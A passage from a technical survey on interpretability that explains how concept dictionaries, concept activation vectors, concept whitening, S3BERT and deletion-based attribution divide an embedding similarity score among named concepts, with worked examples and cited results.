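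A shared active entry is more informative when codes are sparse, because fewer entries overlap by chance. If two codes each have 32 active entries out of 4,096, chosen at random, they share 32 × 32 / 4,096 = 0.25 on average. With 512 active entries each, they share 64. Real concepts aren't equally common, so a common one, such as a studio background, will be active in both codes far more often than this calculation suggests. But a very sparse code also leaves more of each vector in the residual, which can raise or lower the similarity score without being included in the explanation.

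A dictionary fitted on all classes has to account first for the differences between them, because they usually make up most of the squared error. In the earlier example of striped shirts at (10, 0.3) and plain shirts at (10, −0.3), leaving out the class entry adds 100 to the squared error per shirt, while leaving out stripes adds 0.09. A dictionary with a limited number of directions will therefore use them for the classes and leave stripes in the residual. Fitting on one class can be better for same-label pairs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) illustrates CRAFT with crops from images of a single class, parachutes, so the concepts have to describe what varies among parachute pictures.

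However, a one-class dictionary can't compare a shirt with a dress, and it has trouble with properties that every member of the class has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If all the shirts have both collars and sleeves, the dictionary may merge the two into one feature. Adding dresses with sleeves but no collars would help separate them.

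### Training for the cosine

Squared error has another drawback when the aim is to explain a cosine. The same error in angle costs more on a long vector than on a short one, even though the cosine ignores length. Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, built an auto-encoder called CompresSAE that avoids this. They wanted to compress embeddings for a recommender system, but the design also bears on explanations:

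1. It scales each hidden representation to length 1.
2. The encoder keeps the K entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. For the values (5, 2, 0.6, −3) and K = 2, the code is (5, 0, 0, −3).
3. The decoder is ĥ = Vu, with no offset.
4. The loss is 1 − cos(h, ĥ). Training adds this loss for codes with K and with 4K active entries, which helps prevent dead concepts.

Without an offset, the cosine between two rebuilt vectors depends only on their codes. If G = VᵀV is the table of dot products between concept directions, then

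cos(ĥ_x, ĥ_y) = u_xᵀ G u_y / √(u_xᵀ G u_x · u_yᵀ G u_y).

The numerator includes pairs of different concepts. If the directions for stripes and checks are not at right angles, the stripes of one shirt and the checks of another affect the score even though the shirts share no concept. Comparing the codes directly is faster but leaves out these cross-terms.

Kasalický and colleagues turned embeddings with 768 entries into codes with 4,096 entries, of which 32 were non-zero, which cut storage to a twelfth. In a live test with about 8.5 million users per version, the original embeddings raised click-through by 4.86% over an older model, and comparing the codes directly raised it by 3.44%, so the codes kept much of the useful similarity. The test didn't measure whether a person could understand the coordinates, and the researchers didn't try to name them.

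The cosine loss is useful for explanations because training and the score use the same measure. But it ignores vector length, so the codes can't fully explain a dot product or a Euclidean distance. Negative coordinates are also hard to interpret. If two shirts both have −3 on a stripe concept, this shared value adds to their similarity even though neither shirt is striped. Both might be plain, or they might share whatever property lies in the opposite direction.

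### Naming a coordinate

The stripe concept in the garment dictionary is number 1184. Roberts and colleagues named it from the four image patches that activate it most, all of which showed stripes. Their heatmap of where the concept was active on the shirt they were explaining also followed the stripes. They call it the stripe concept "for this dataset", which is sensible because patches from a different collection might have suggested another name.

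The examples that activate a concept most strongly may not be typical of it. Among the 250 garments that activated the stripe concept most, Roberts and colleagues found separate groups of printed T-shirts, garments with straps, short-sleeved striped shirts and long-sleeved ones. Inputs that don't activate a concept also help to interpret it. Fel and colleagues found a concept in DINOv2 that was active on barbers but not on their clients. Someone who had seen only the barbers might have called it "person" or "barbershop".

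For text, a language model can name the concepts. Paulo and Belrose had one describe each concept from text that activated it, then scored how well the description separated 100 passages that activated the concept from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72. But a concept can have a good description without being stable across runs. One concept, for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, but its best match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic methods found plausible descriptions even for concepts from an untrained network.

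### Two earlier designs

Before sparse auto-encoders became the standard, some researchers trained them to keep only what a prediction needed. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, attached a small explanation network to a layer of an image classifier. It compressed the layer into a few features, E₁ to E_m, for one class at a time. Its loss had three main parts:

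- **Faithfulness:** the squared error when a weighted sum of the features stands in for the classifier's score for the class.
- **Sparse reconstruction:** (1/d) Σ log(1 + q·Q_j), where Q_j is the average squared error on entry j of the layer and q is a setting. The logarithm rises slowly for large errors, so the network can give up on some entries altogether.
- **Pull-away term:** the average squared cosine between the activations of two features across the training set. It discourages features that rise and fall together.

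"Sparse" therefore means here that the auto-encoder has to rebuild only some entries of the layer, whereas in a modern sparse auto-encoder it means that few concepts are active for each input.

Qi and colleagues used five features for each of 200 bird species. For the European goldfinch, the two most important seemed to be golden feathers, which contributed 63.1 to one image's score, and a red forehead, which contributed 15.2. When they replaced the classifier's score with the approximation, the predicted species stayed the same for 99.99% of test images. When they used a five-feature auto-encoder trained only to rebuild the layer, it stayed the same for 69%.

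A short code that rebuilds hidden representations well can thus miss what the label depends on. Conversely, features chosen for the goldfinch score could omit a leafy background that makes the network treat two goldfinch pictures as similar. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of the design, notes that layers closer to the prediction give higher-level concepts and make the prediction easier to reproduce.

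Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, represent what a layer encodes as images rather than coordinates. Their method, ClaDec, freezes a classifier and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input image from one of the classifier's layers. Decoders blur images, so a detail can be missing from the reconstruction even if the classifier kept it. For comparison, they trained an ordinary auto-encoder with the same architecture, in which the encoder and decoder both learn to reconstruct images. If a detail appears in the ordinary auto-encoder's reconstruction but not in ClaDec's, the classifier probably discarded it.

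On small pictures of handbags, ClaDec and the ordinary auto-encoder both lost the fine texture, but only ClaDec lost the shades of grey. The classifier's layer had apparently kept a typical handbag shape and dropped the grey tones. Both methods lost more detail at layers closer to the output. In one network trained on clothing, ClaDec's reconstruction error rose from 0.038 at the earliest of five layers to 0.24 at the last, while the ordinary auto-encoder's rose from 0.002 to 0.038.

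Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the reconstructions to check that ClaDec's pictures kept what mattered for the label. For the earliest of the five layers in a network trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49% with ClaDec's pictures and 43% with the ordinary auto-encoder's, although ClaDec's looked less like the originals. For the last layer, accuracy was 31% with ClaDec's pictures and 37% with the ordinary auto-encoder's, so ClaDec's pictures are a less reliable guide there.

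ClaDec can help decide which layer to explain, although it doesn't divide a similarity score. If a layer has lost the shades of grey, no dictionary fitted to it can show that two handbags are similar because both are dark grey. A detail missing from the decoder's pictures suggests that the layer has lost it, but the decoder may instead have failed to turn it back into pixels.

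## Learning concept coordinates from named concepts and by distillation

An auto-encoder trained without labels may have no coordinate for the concept someone wants to examine. One can instead choose the concepts first, then find or create coordinates for them in the layer. For example, a shop that wants to know whether a network treats two shirts as similar because both are striped can start with pictures of stripes.

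### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard way to do this without changing the network:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random inputs. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the hidden representations at the chosen layer.
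3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It predicts the concept when w·h + b is above zero.
4. Take the vector w, which is at right angles to the classifier's boundary. This is the concept activation vector.

With w scaled to length 1, w·h is an input's coordinate for the concept. One can also rank inputs by the cosine between h and w. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes this way, using a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

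Training on any two sets of inputs produces such a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random inputs, and keep a concept only if its effect on a class label is consistent. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the vector as a random quantity with a mean and a covariance. For a similarity explanation, one would check whether the concept's contribution to the similarity score stays about the same across repeats.

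Vectors fitted one at a time can also overlap. Kim and colleagues note that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal. Projecting a representation onto each vector separately then counts the overlap twice. For example, projecting (1, 0) onto the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives coordinates 1 and 0.6, but adding the directions in those amounts gives (1.36, 0.48). Using several concept activation vectors as a dictionary therefore requires fitting their coordinates jointly.

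A more serious problem is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the representation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares w with the difference between the means of the examples and the non-examples. The classifier turns w away from directions with a lot of unrelated variation, so the two vectors point the same way only when that variation is equal in all directions.

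Suppose that striped garments differ from plain ones by (4, 0) on average, and that within each group the two entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier then points along (1, −0.8). Removing that direction from every vector leaves the classifier unable to detect stripes, but the average difference between striped and plain garments only shrinks from 4 to 2.5. The remaining difference still affects the similarity score, so the difference of means is the better choice for concept deletion. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses vectors of this kind, called Pattern-CAVs.

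High accuracy doesn't show that a vector captures its concept either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on a layer of ResNet50. For each kind, they then collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly accepted, such as images without horses that it had classified as horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other images without the object. Although the second classifiers were trained on no images of their objects, they detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing.

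The average cosine between the two vectors for an object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for a sink and a toilet. Much of a "horse" vector may therefore represent things that tend to appear with horses, and an explanation could attribute a similarity to "horse" when it comes from a grassy field. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got better-aligned vectors from classifiers that take the object's position in the image into account.

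### Rotating a layer to fit the concepts

A layer may have no clean direction for a concept, because ordinary training doesn't require it to keep the concept's examples together. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) retrains the network so that each chosen concept gets its own axis.

Their module first whitens the layer:

ψ(h) = W(h − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

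where μ is the mean of the hidden representations and Σ is their covariance. After this step every entry has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two entries are correlated. The module then applies a rotation Qᵀ. The columns q₁, …, q_k of Q are the concept axes, and training chooses them to maximise

Σ_j (average of q_j·ψ(h) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I.

The constraint keeps the axes at right angles, so the concepts can't overlap the way separate concept activation vectors do. The coordinate of concept j is q_j·ψ(h).

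Chen and colleagues replaced a normalisation layer in a trained network with the module and continued training for one pass over the data. After every 20 batches of training on the labels, they updated Q using a batch of concept examples. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four networks they tried.

Similarity changed much more. In an ordinary ResNet18, images of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, and whitening reduced this to 0.05. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Training the ordinary layer to classify the concepts, without whitening it, lowered the ratio only to 0.85.

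The formulas explain part of this change. A rotation preserves dot products, so the dot product of two inputs after the module is (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ) for any rotation Q. The rotation only changes how much each concept contributes to the score, but whitening changes the score by giving every direction the same variance. If an entry that tracks the class has variance 100 and one that tracks stripes has variance 0.09, stripes count as much as the class after whitening. Whitening can therefore change why two shirts are similar even if their labels stay the same.

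The name of an axis can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues placed the module at the second layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. With the module at the sixteenth layer, the highest images showed airplanes. Chen and colleagues also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as airplanes and sky, and suggest giving each group of related concepts its own set of correlated axes.

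### Named concepts with room for the rest

A list of named concepts will rarely cover everything that makes two inputs similar. Nobody may have thought to list the studio wall, for example. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, deal with this by adding a free part, which works like an ordinary sparse auto-encoder, to a set of named concepts. The vision network stays frozen:

1. For each training image, one model records whether a concept such as "beard" is present, and another marks where it is.
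2. A concept tokenizer learns to predict two things from the layer's activations: a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a mask showing its position.
3. A concept aggregator learns to rebuild the activations from the scores and masks. Call its output ĥ_concept.
4. A free tokenizer T and a free aggregator A learn to rebuild what is left, by minimising ‖A(T(h)) + ĥ_concept − h‖² plus a penalty on the size of T(h) that keeps it sparse.

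Each step keeps the earlier parts fixed, so the free part has to fit whatever the named concepts leave over.

To test the separation, Ding and colleagues used pictures of faces and only facial concepts, so the concept part should rebuild the face better than the background. In three early layers of a ResNet-18, the concept part's error on the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times its error on the face. For a rival method that learned only from whether each concept was present, the ratio was 0.98 to 1.02. They also raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" and fed the rebuilt activations back into the network, which then correctly classified some pictures of men that it had classified as women.

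Ding and colleagues didn't apply the method to similarity. They describe the concept part and the free part as orthogonal, but none of their losses enforces this, so the dot product of two rebuilt inputs can contain cross-terms between one input's concept part and the other's free part, like those between stripes and checks. If these cross-terms are large, no single percentage can measure how much of the similarity the named concepts account for. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that the masks work better for beards than for textures or the overall style of a picture.

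Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a similar design for text in *AlignSAE*. They trained a sparse auto-encoder on GPT-2 without labels, then trained it further to reserve six entries, or slots, for six relations such as "birth city". Another 10,000 entries stayed free, but training penalised correlation between them and the slots. Swapping one relation for another in the code changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. But they caution that the neat match between slots and concepts comes from the supervision and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. *CASL* (2026), which studies image generators, instead leaves the unsupervised code unchanged and learns a linear map from some of its entries to named concepts.

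### Splitting a sentence embedding into aspects of meaning

The methods described so far learn from labels on single inputs, but Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, train on similarity scores. Their model, S3BERT, is a version of SBERT, a network that turns each sentence into an embedding. S3BERT divides the embedding into blocks so that the cosine between two sentences' corresponding blocks measures their similarity in one respect, such as negation.

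The training scores come from existing and new metrics that compare the abstract meaning representations of two sentences, either as a whole or in one respect. An abstract meaning representation is a graph of the events and entities in a sentence and how they relate, including who does what to whom. The metrics are easy to interpret but slow, because a program first has to turn each sentence into a graph. This takes 31 minutes for 1,000 pairs, whereas S3BERT needs about a second. S3BERT distills the metrics into its embedding, so it needs the graphs only for training.

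S3BERT's embedding has 384 entries. Fifteen blocks F₁, …, F₁₅ of 16 entries each correspond to the 15 metrics, and the other 144 entries form a residual R for everything else. For a pair of sentences s and s′, the first loss fits the blocks to the metrics:

L_decomp = (1/15) Σ_k [M_k − β_k cos(F_k, F′_k)]².

M_k is the score from metric k, between 0 and 1, and β_k is a learned scaling factor. The second loss keeps the overall score close to that of the original network:

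L_cons = [cos(T(s), T(s′)) − cos(S(s), S(s′))]².

The teacher T is a frozen copy of SBERT, and S is the network in training. The two losses have equal weight. The second loss needs no graphs, so it can use all 4,096 pairings of sentences in a batch of 64 pairs.

Opitz and Frank collected 1.5 million pairs of similar sentences from image captions, duplicate questions and an inference dataset. For each pair, they made a contrasting one by replacing the second sentence's graph with one from a random pair. Parsing took about three weeks and computing the metrics about three days. They trained only SBERT's last two layers.

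They then checked whether each block's cosine ranked 2,500 new pairs in the same order as its metric. All three baselines use the original SBERT. One takes the cosine of the full embedding for every aspect, another assigns embedding entries to aspects at random, and the third uses an optimisation program to give each aspect the entries that best track its metric. The table shows rank correlations for six of the 15 aspects.

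| Aspect | Full embedding | Random blocks | Optimised blocks | S3BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (node labels) | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.723 | 0.740 |
| Semantic roles | 0.483 | 0.408 | 0.449 | 0.608 |
| Coreference | 0.232 | 0.103 | 0.136 | 0.433 |
| Named entities | −0.144 | −0.011 | −0.003 | 0.511 |
| Negation | −0.020 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.330 |
| Quantifiers | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.746 |

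The largest gains are for named entities, negation and quantifiers, which the original embedding hardly tracked. The correlation for negation is still weak. Dropping the second loss raises it only to 0.345, so the requirement to agree with the teacher doesn't explain the weakness.

Without the second loss, though, the overall score correlates much less with human similarity ratings. On STSb, a standard set of rated sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.831 for SBERT, 0.837 for S3BERT, and 0.517 for S3BERT trained without the second loss. On pairs of arguments about controversial topics, the corresponding correlations were 0.542, 0.564 and 0.282.

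For example, S3BERT gives "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" an overall similarity of 0.77, with 0.90 for concepts and −0.30 for negation. The concept and negation scores show that the sentences are about the same things but one denies what the other asserts, which can't be seen from SBERT's single score of 0.80.

The block scores need careful reading. When neither sentence has any structure of a given kind, the metric counts this as full agreement and returns 1. A high negation score therefore often means that neither sentence contains a negation. A block's cosine also isn't its contribution to the overall score, which is a weighted sum:

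cos(e, e′) = Σ_k w_k cos(F_k, F′_k) + w_R cos(R, R′), with w_k = ‖F_k‖ ‖F′_k‖ / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

where e and e′ are the full embeddings and w_R is the corresponding weight for the residual. If all entries are about equally large, each block has a weight of 16/384, or about 0.04, and the residual has 0.375. A fall in the negation cosine from 1 to −0.3 would then lower the overall score by only about 0.05.

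The residual, the part of the embedding without a name, may explain most of the ranking. On STSb, its cosine had a rank correlation of 0.993 with S3BERT's overall score, so it ordered the pairs almost exactly as the whole embedding did. Among the blocks for a single aspect, the concepts block had the highest correlation, at 0.883.

Some blocks also fail to capture the concept they are named after. "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo" differ only in who does what to whom, yet the semantic-roles block gives them a similarity of 0.96. Their overall score is 0.99, while people rated the pair 0.63. More generally, Opitz and colleagues note that only the similarity between two blocks is meaningful, so a single sentence's negation block can't be read as an amount of negation.

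### Distilling a classifier

Distillation can also start from a classifier's outputs. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built a simpler model, or surrogate, that predicts a network's labels from the way its layers group the inputs. They chose four layers of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, an auto-encoder compressed the activations to 20 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 15 clusters. A layer's prediction for input x is

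p(y | x) = Σ_k p(y | z_k) p(z_k | x),

where p(z_k | x) is the probability that x belongs to cluster k, and p(y | z_k) is how often training images in that cluster have label y. The surrogate averages the predictions of the four layers.

Liu and Arık define fidelity as the share of inputs for which the surrogate predicts the same label as the network. On CIFAR-10 test images, fidelity was 0.923, and the surrogate's accuracy was 0.845 against the network's 0.869. On CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels, fidelity was only 0.61, and the surrogate's accuracy was 0.51 against the network's 0.59.

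The clusters changed from layer to layer. In the earliest layer, they mostly reflected colour and simple shapes, so a cat and a frog with similar outlines and grey-green colours fell into the same cluster. In the last layer, a cluster usually contained examples of a single label, and sometimes only a specific kind of example. One contained only whole-body images of horses facing the same way. A user can weight the layers differently to find neighbours that are alike in colour or in class.

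In 316 trials with CIFAR-100, 18 people chose which of 12 training images was most similar to a test image. They chose one of the surrogate's neighbours 130 times, an image with the same fine label 117 times, and a neighbour from the network's last layer before the output 56 times. This shows that the surrogate finds images that look alike to people, but not that the network relies on the same likeness. The last layer's neighbours better reflect what the network's output depends on.

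Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add distillation to non-negative matrix factorisation, the method behind CRAFT. As Qi and colleagues found with birds, a code that rebuilds a layer well can still miss what the label depends on. FACE therefore minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q),

where A, U and V are the hidden representations, codes and concept directions, as in CRAFT. The head gives class probabilities p for the original vectors and q for the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c), is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

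The table gives results for a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. ICE is an earlier factorisation method. The deletion score is higher when removing the most important concepts lowers the network's accuracy faster. Unlike concept deletion for similarity, it measures how concepts affect label prediction.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
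| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

FACE matches the network's predictions best, though its lead over CRAFT is small here. The lead was larger on a second network, MobileNetV2, where FACE had a KL divergence of 0.221 and CRAFT 0.400. By Pinsker's inequality, the total change in the class probabilities is at most √(2 KL). For a divergence of 0.22, this limit is 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, so substantial changes remain possible. With four kinds of face pictures, the divergence fell to 0.021 and the limit to 0.20.

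The extra term can change which concept seems to matter most. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur first. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people find the new concepts easier or harder to understand.

FACE also had the highest reconstruction error in the table. That is acceptable for explaining a label, but a similarity score depends on the whole vector, including parts that the head does not use. FACE learns a separate dictionary for each class, which suits same-label pairs, but its second term is not designed to preserve their similarity scores. A version for similarity would need a term like S3BERT's second loss, which penalises changes in the scores of pairs.

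### Explaining a frozen network or a retrained one

Concept activation vectors, Concept-SAE, the clustering surrogate and FACE leave the network's weights unchanged, while concept whitening and S3BERT retrain them. Explanations from a method that retrains the network apply to the retrained network, not the original. A method that leaves the network frozen may find no direction for the concept someone wants.

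Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say a direction may be missing because the network never learned the concept or because it encodes the concept non-linearly. Either problem usually shows up as low classifier accuracy. The optimised blocks in the S3BERT experiment may be an example, since choosing among SBERT's existing entries gave a correlation of just 0.034 for negation. But that baseline could only pick whole entries, and a direction that combines them with different weights might have done better.

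Failing to find a direction can be informative. If SBERT's score hardly depends on negation, that helps explain why it rates the two cheese sentences as so similar. S3BERT's negation block measures a difference that retraining made much easier to find, so the block may not describe anything that influenced SBERT's score. The two networks' overall scores differ by at most 0.03 in the 11 examples that Opitz and Frank list. But equal scores can have different causes, as with the two garment pairs that both had a cosine of 0.9.

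Retraining is less of a problem if the user can replace the old network with the new one, because the explanation then describes the network in use. *iBERT* (2025) trains a text encoder that builds every embedding from a sparse mixture of "sense vectors", so there is no earlier network to misrepresent. Explaining a score that SBERT has already produced requires a method for frozen networks. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) offers one for text. It learns a dictionary of concepts for the token embeddings and follows them through the averaging step into the sentence embedding, but the user can't choose the concepts in advance.

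An explanation can still be unfaithful when the network is frozen, because the added parts have to be trained. The clustering surrogate predicted a different label from its network for 39% of the CIFAR-100 images, so its clusters can't explain the network's decisions on those images.

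## Dividing a similarity score among concepts

Once two inputs have concept coordinates, we can calculate how much each concept adds to their similarity score. This takes one multiplication per concept if all the concept directions are at right angles. In most dictionaries, though, some directions overlap, so part of the score comes from pairs of different concepts, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide that part among the concepts.

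### Cross terms

Suppose a dictionary rebuilds two hidden representations exactly, as a = Σ_i u_i v_i and b = Σ_j w_j v_j. Multiplying out the sums gives

a·b = Σ_i Σ_j u_i w_j (v_i·v_j) = Σ_i u_i w_i ‖v_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} u_i w_j (v_i·v_j).

The terms with i = j come from concepts that both inputs contain. The terms with i ≠ j are cross terms, such as the one between one shirt's stripes and another's checks. A cross term is zero when the two concepts' directions are at right angles.

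Suppose a dictionary has two concepts of length 1, fur = (1, 0) and grass = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, perhaps because the network learned from many pictures of animals on lawns. Photograph A shows a dog on grass and has the code (2, 1). Photograph B shows a dog on a sofa and has the code (2, 0). Then a = (2.6, 0.8), b = (2, 0) and a·b = 5.2. Shared fur accounts for 2 × 2 = 4. The other 1.2 is a cross term, 1 × 2 × 0.6, between the grass in A and the fur in B, so the grass in A raises the dot product even though B has no grass.

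One way to avoid cross terms is to use axes at right angles. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) transforms embeddings with independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data vary independently. The cosine of two transformed embeddings is then a sum of one product per axis, and each product measures the meaning they share on that axis. But a layer with 768 entries can have at most 768 directions at right angles, and a sparse auto-encoder usually learns several times that many concepts.

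*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the overlap in such a dictionary by the average absolute cosine between pairs of concept directions, which is 0 when all the directions are at right angles. Even a low average can matter, because there are so many pairs. Two codes with the same 32 active concepts produce 32 matching terms and 992 cross terms. If every active coordinate were 1 and every two directions had a cosine of 0.02, the matching terms would add up to 32 and the cross terms to almost 20. Real dictionaries also contain negative cosines, which offset part of the cross-term total.

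Sometimes the whole score comes from cross terms. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) studies networks that embed images and text in the same space. An autoencoder can learn one set of concepts for images and another for text. A photograph and its caption can then have very similar embeddings but no active concept in common, so a list of their shared concepts would be empty.

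### Multiplying, subtracting and deleting

Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, compare two images by taking the cosine similarity of their concept codes, a measure they call CSIM. To explain a score, they multiply the codes entry by entry to show what the images share, or subtract one code from the other to show how they differ. The product and the difference correspond roughly to the common and distinctive features in Tversky's model. The paper leaves the question of which explanation is best to future work.

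Multiplication explains CSIM exactly, since the products add up to its numerator, but it doesn't explain the network's own score because it ignores cross terms. For the two dogs, the cosine is 0.894 between the codes and 0.956 between the hidden representations. Multiplication also assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, each product must be multiplied by ‖v_i‖².

Subtracting one image's concept values from the other's gives differences that change sign when the images are swapped. The similarity score stays the same, so no weighted sum of the differences can track it. The differences still show which image has more of a concept.

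The third rule is the concept deletion that Roberts and colleagues used for the striped shirt and blouse. For a similarity measure f, the importance of concept k is

e_k(a, b) = [f(a, b) − f(a − u_k v_k, b)] + [f(a, b) − f(a, b − w_k v_k)].

The method removes the concept from one input, measures the drop in similarity, does the same for the other input, and adds the two drops. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. Removing the concept from both inputs at once would work badly for the Euclidean distance. Both dogs have a fur coordinate of 2, so subtracting it from both vectors would leave the distance unchanged, and fur would appear not to matter.

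The table applies all three rules to the two dogs.

| Rule | Fur | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply coordinates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtract coordinates (A − B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete, dot product | 9.2 | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Delete, cosine | undefined | −0.044 | undefined |
| Delete, negative Euclidean distance | 2.33 | −1 | 1.33 |

For the dot product, deleting fur from A lowers the score from 5.2 to 1.2, and deleting it from B lowers the score to 0, so fur gets 4 + 5.2 = 9.2. Deleting grass from A lowers the score to 4, and B has no grass to delete, so grass gets 1.2.

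### Completeness for the dot product

The two deletion scores add up to 10.4, which is twice the dot product. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always happens when the measure is the dot product and the dictionary rebuilds both vectors exactly. The proof has three steps:

1. Deleting concept i from a lowers the dot product by a·b − (a − u_i v_i)·b = u_i v_i·b. Deleting it from b lowers the dot product by w_i v_i·a.
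2. The importance of concept i is therefore e_i = u_i v_i·b + w_i v_i·a.
3. Summing over all concepts gives (Σ_i u_i v_i)·b + (Σ_i w_i v_i)·a. The sums in brackets are a and b, so the total is a·b + b·a = 2 a·b.

This is completeness in the sense that the contributions add up to the quantity they explain. The factor of 2 appears because the method deletes every concept twice, once from each input. Halving the scores gives contributions that add up to the dot product itself, and the formula for e_i shows what they contain:

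½e_i = u_i w_i ‖v_i‖² + ½ Σ_{j≠i} (u_i w_j + u_j w_i)(v_i·v_j).

Each concept gets its own matching term and half of every cross term it takes part in. For the dogs, fur gets 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 and grass gets 0.6. This division is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, if the payoff of a set of concepts is the dot product that remains when both inputs keep only those concepts. The equal split is still a convention, because nothing in the network determines whether the 1.2 belongs to fur or to grass.

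Real dictionaries don't rebuild vectors exactly. If a and b have residuals r_a and r_b, the same steps give a total of

2 a·b − r_a·b − r_b·a,

so the deletion scores miss whatever the residuals contribute. Suppose the dictionary contained fur but not grass. Fur would still get 9.2, but the residual of A would be (0.6, 0.8), and 1.2 of the 10.4 would be missing. Anyone who has both vectors can compute this gap and report it next to the concepts.

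### The truck and the car

With Roberts and colleagues' ten-concept dictionary, deleting the truck from one collage lowered its similarity to another that had a car instead. A cross term probably explains this. Trucks and cars share features, so their concept directions would have overlapped. The cross term u_truck w_car (v_truck·v_car) would then be positive, and deleting the truck would remove it.

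Multiplication would give the truck a score of zero because only one collage contains a truck. Deletion gives it a positive score, which better reflects what the network computes, since the truck's vector does bring the collages closer together. But a reader who sees "truck" on a list of reasons for similarity will probably assume that both collages contain a truck. Listing the cross term separately, as "truck in one, car in the other", would prevent this. However, if each input has 32 active concepts, there would be 1,024 pairs to list, though most may contribute little.

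Because of this overlap, Roberts and colleagues deleted only shared concepts when they tested how deletion affects the score. They expect larger dictionaries to reduce the problem but not to remove it.

### Why the cosine gives different answers

The completeness theorem doesn't cover the cosine or the Euclidean distance, the two measures Roberts and colleagues use in their experiments. Neither is linear in its inputs, so the effects of separate deletions need not add up. The concept scores may still track similarity well, and in their tests a linear regression on these scores predicted the cosine closely.

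A concept's score can have a different sign under the cosine than under the dot product. Deleting grass from A leaves (2, 0), which points the same way as B, so the cosine rises from 0.956 to 1 and grass gets −0.044, compared with +1.2 under the dot product. Both scores are correct. Adding grass to A raises the dot product by 30%, from 4 to 5.2, but it lengthens A's vector by 36%, from 2 to 2.72, and the cosine falls because it divides by that length.

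Deletion can also make the cosine undefined, because deleting fur from B leaves the zero vector, which has no direction. Software often returns 0 in this case, which makes fur's importance depend on a programming choice. A vector with dozens of active concepts will rarely become zero this way, though a few strong concepts may account for most of its length.

One alternative is to keep the original lengths fixed and divide the dot-product scores by ‖a‖‖b‖, which is 5.44 here. Fur then gets 1.69 and grass 0.22, which add up to 1.91, twice the cosine. This restores completeness, but the scores now show how the numerator of the cosine divides among the concepts. Recomputing the lengths instead shows how the cosine would change if a concept were absent. The two methods differ in this example on whether grass helps, so anyone explaining a cosine should state which one they used.

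### How arbitrary a cosine can be

The cosine itself may also be partly an accidental result of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. People often use the cosine between two item vectors to find similar items, although training doesn't directly optimize that cosine.

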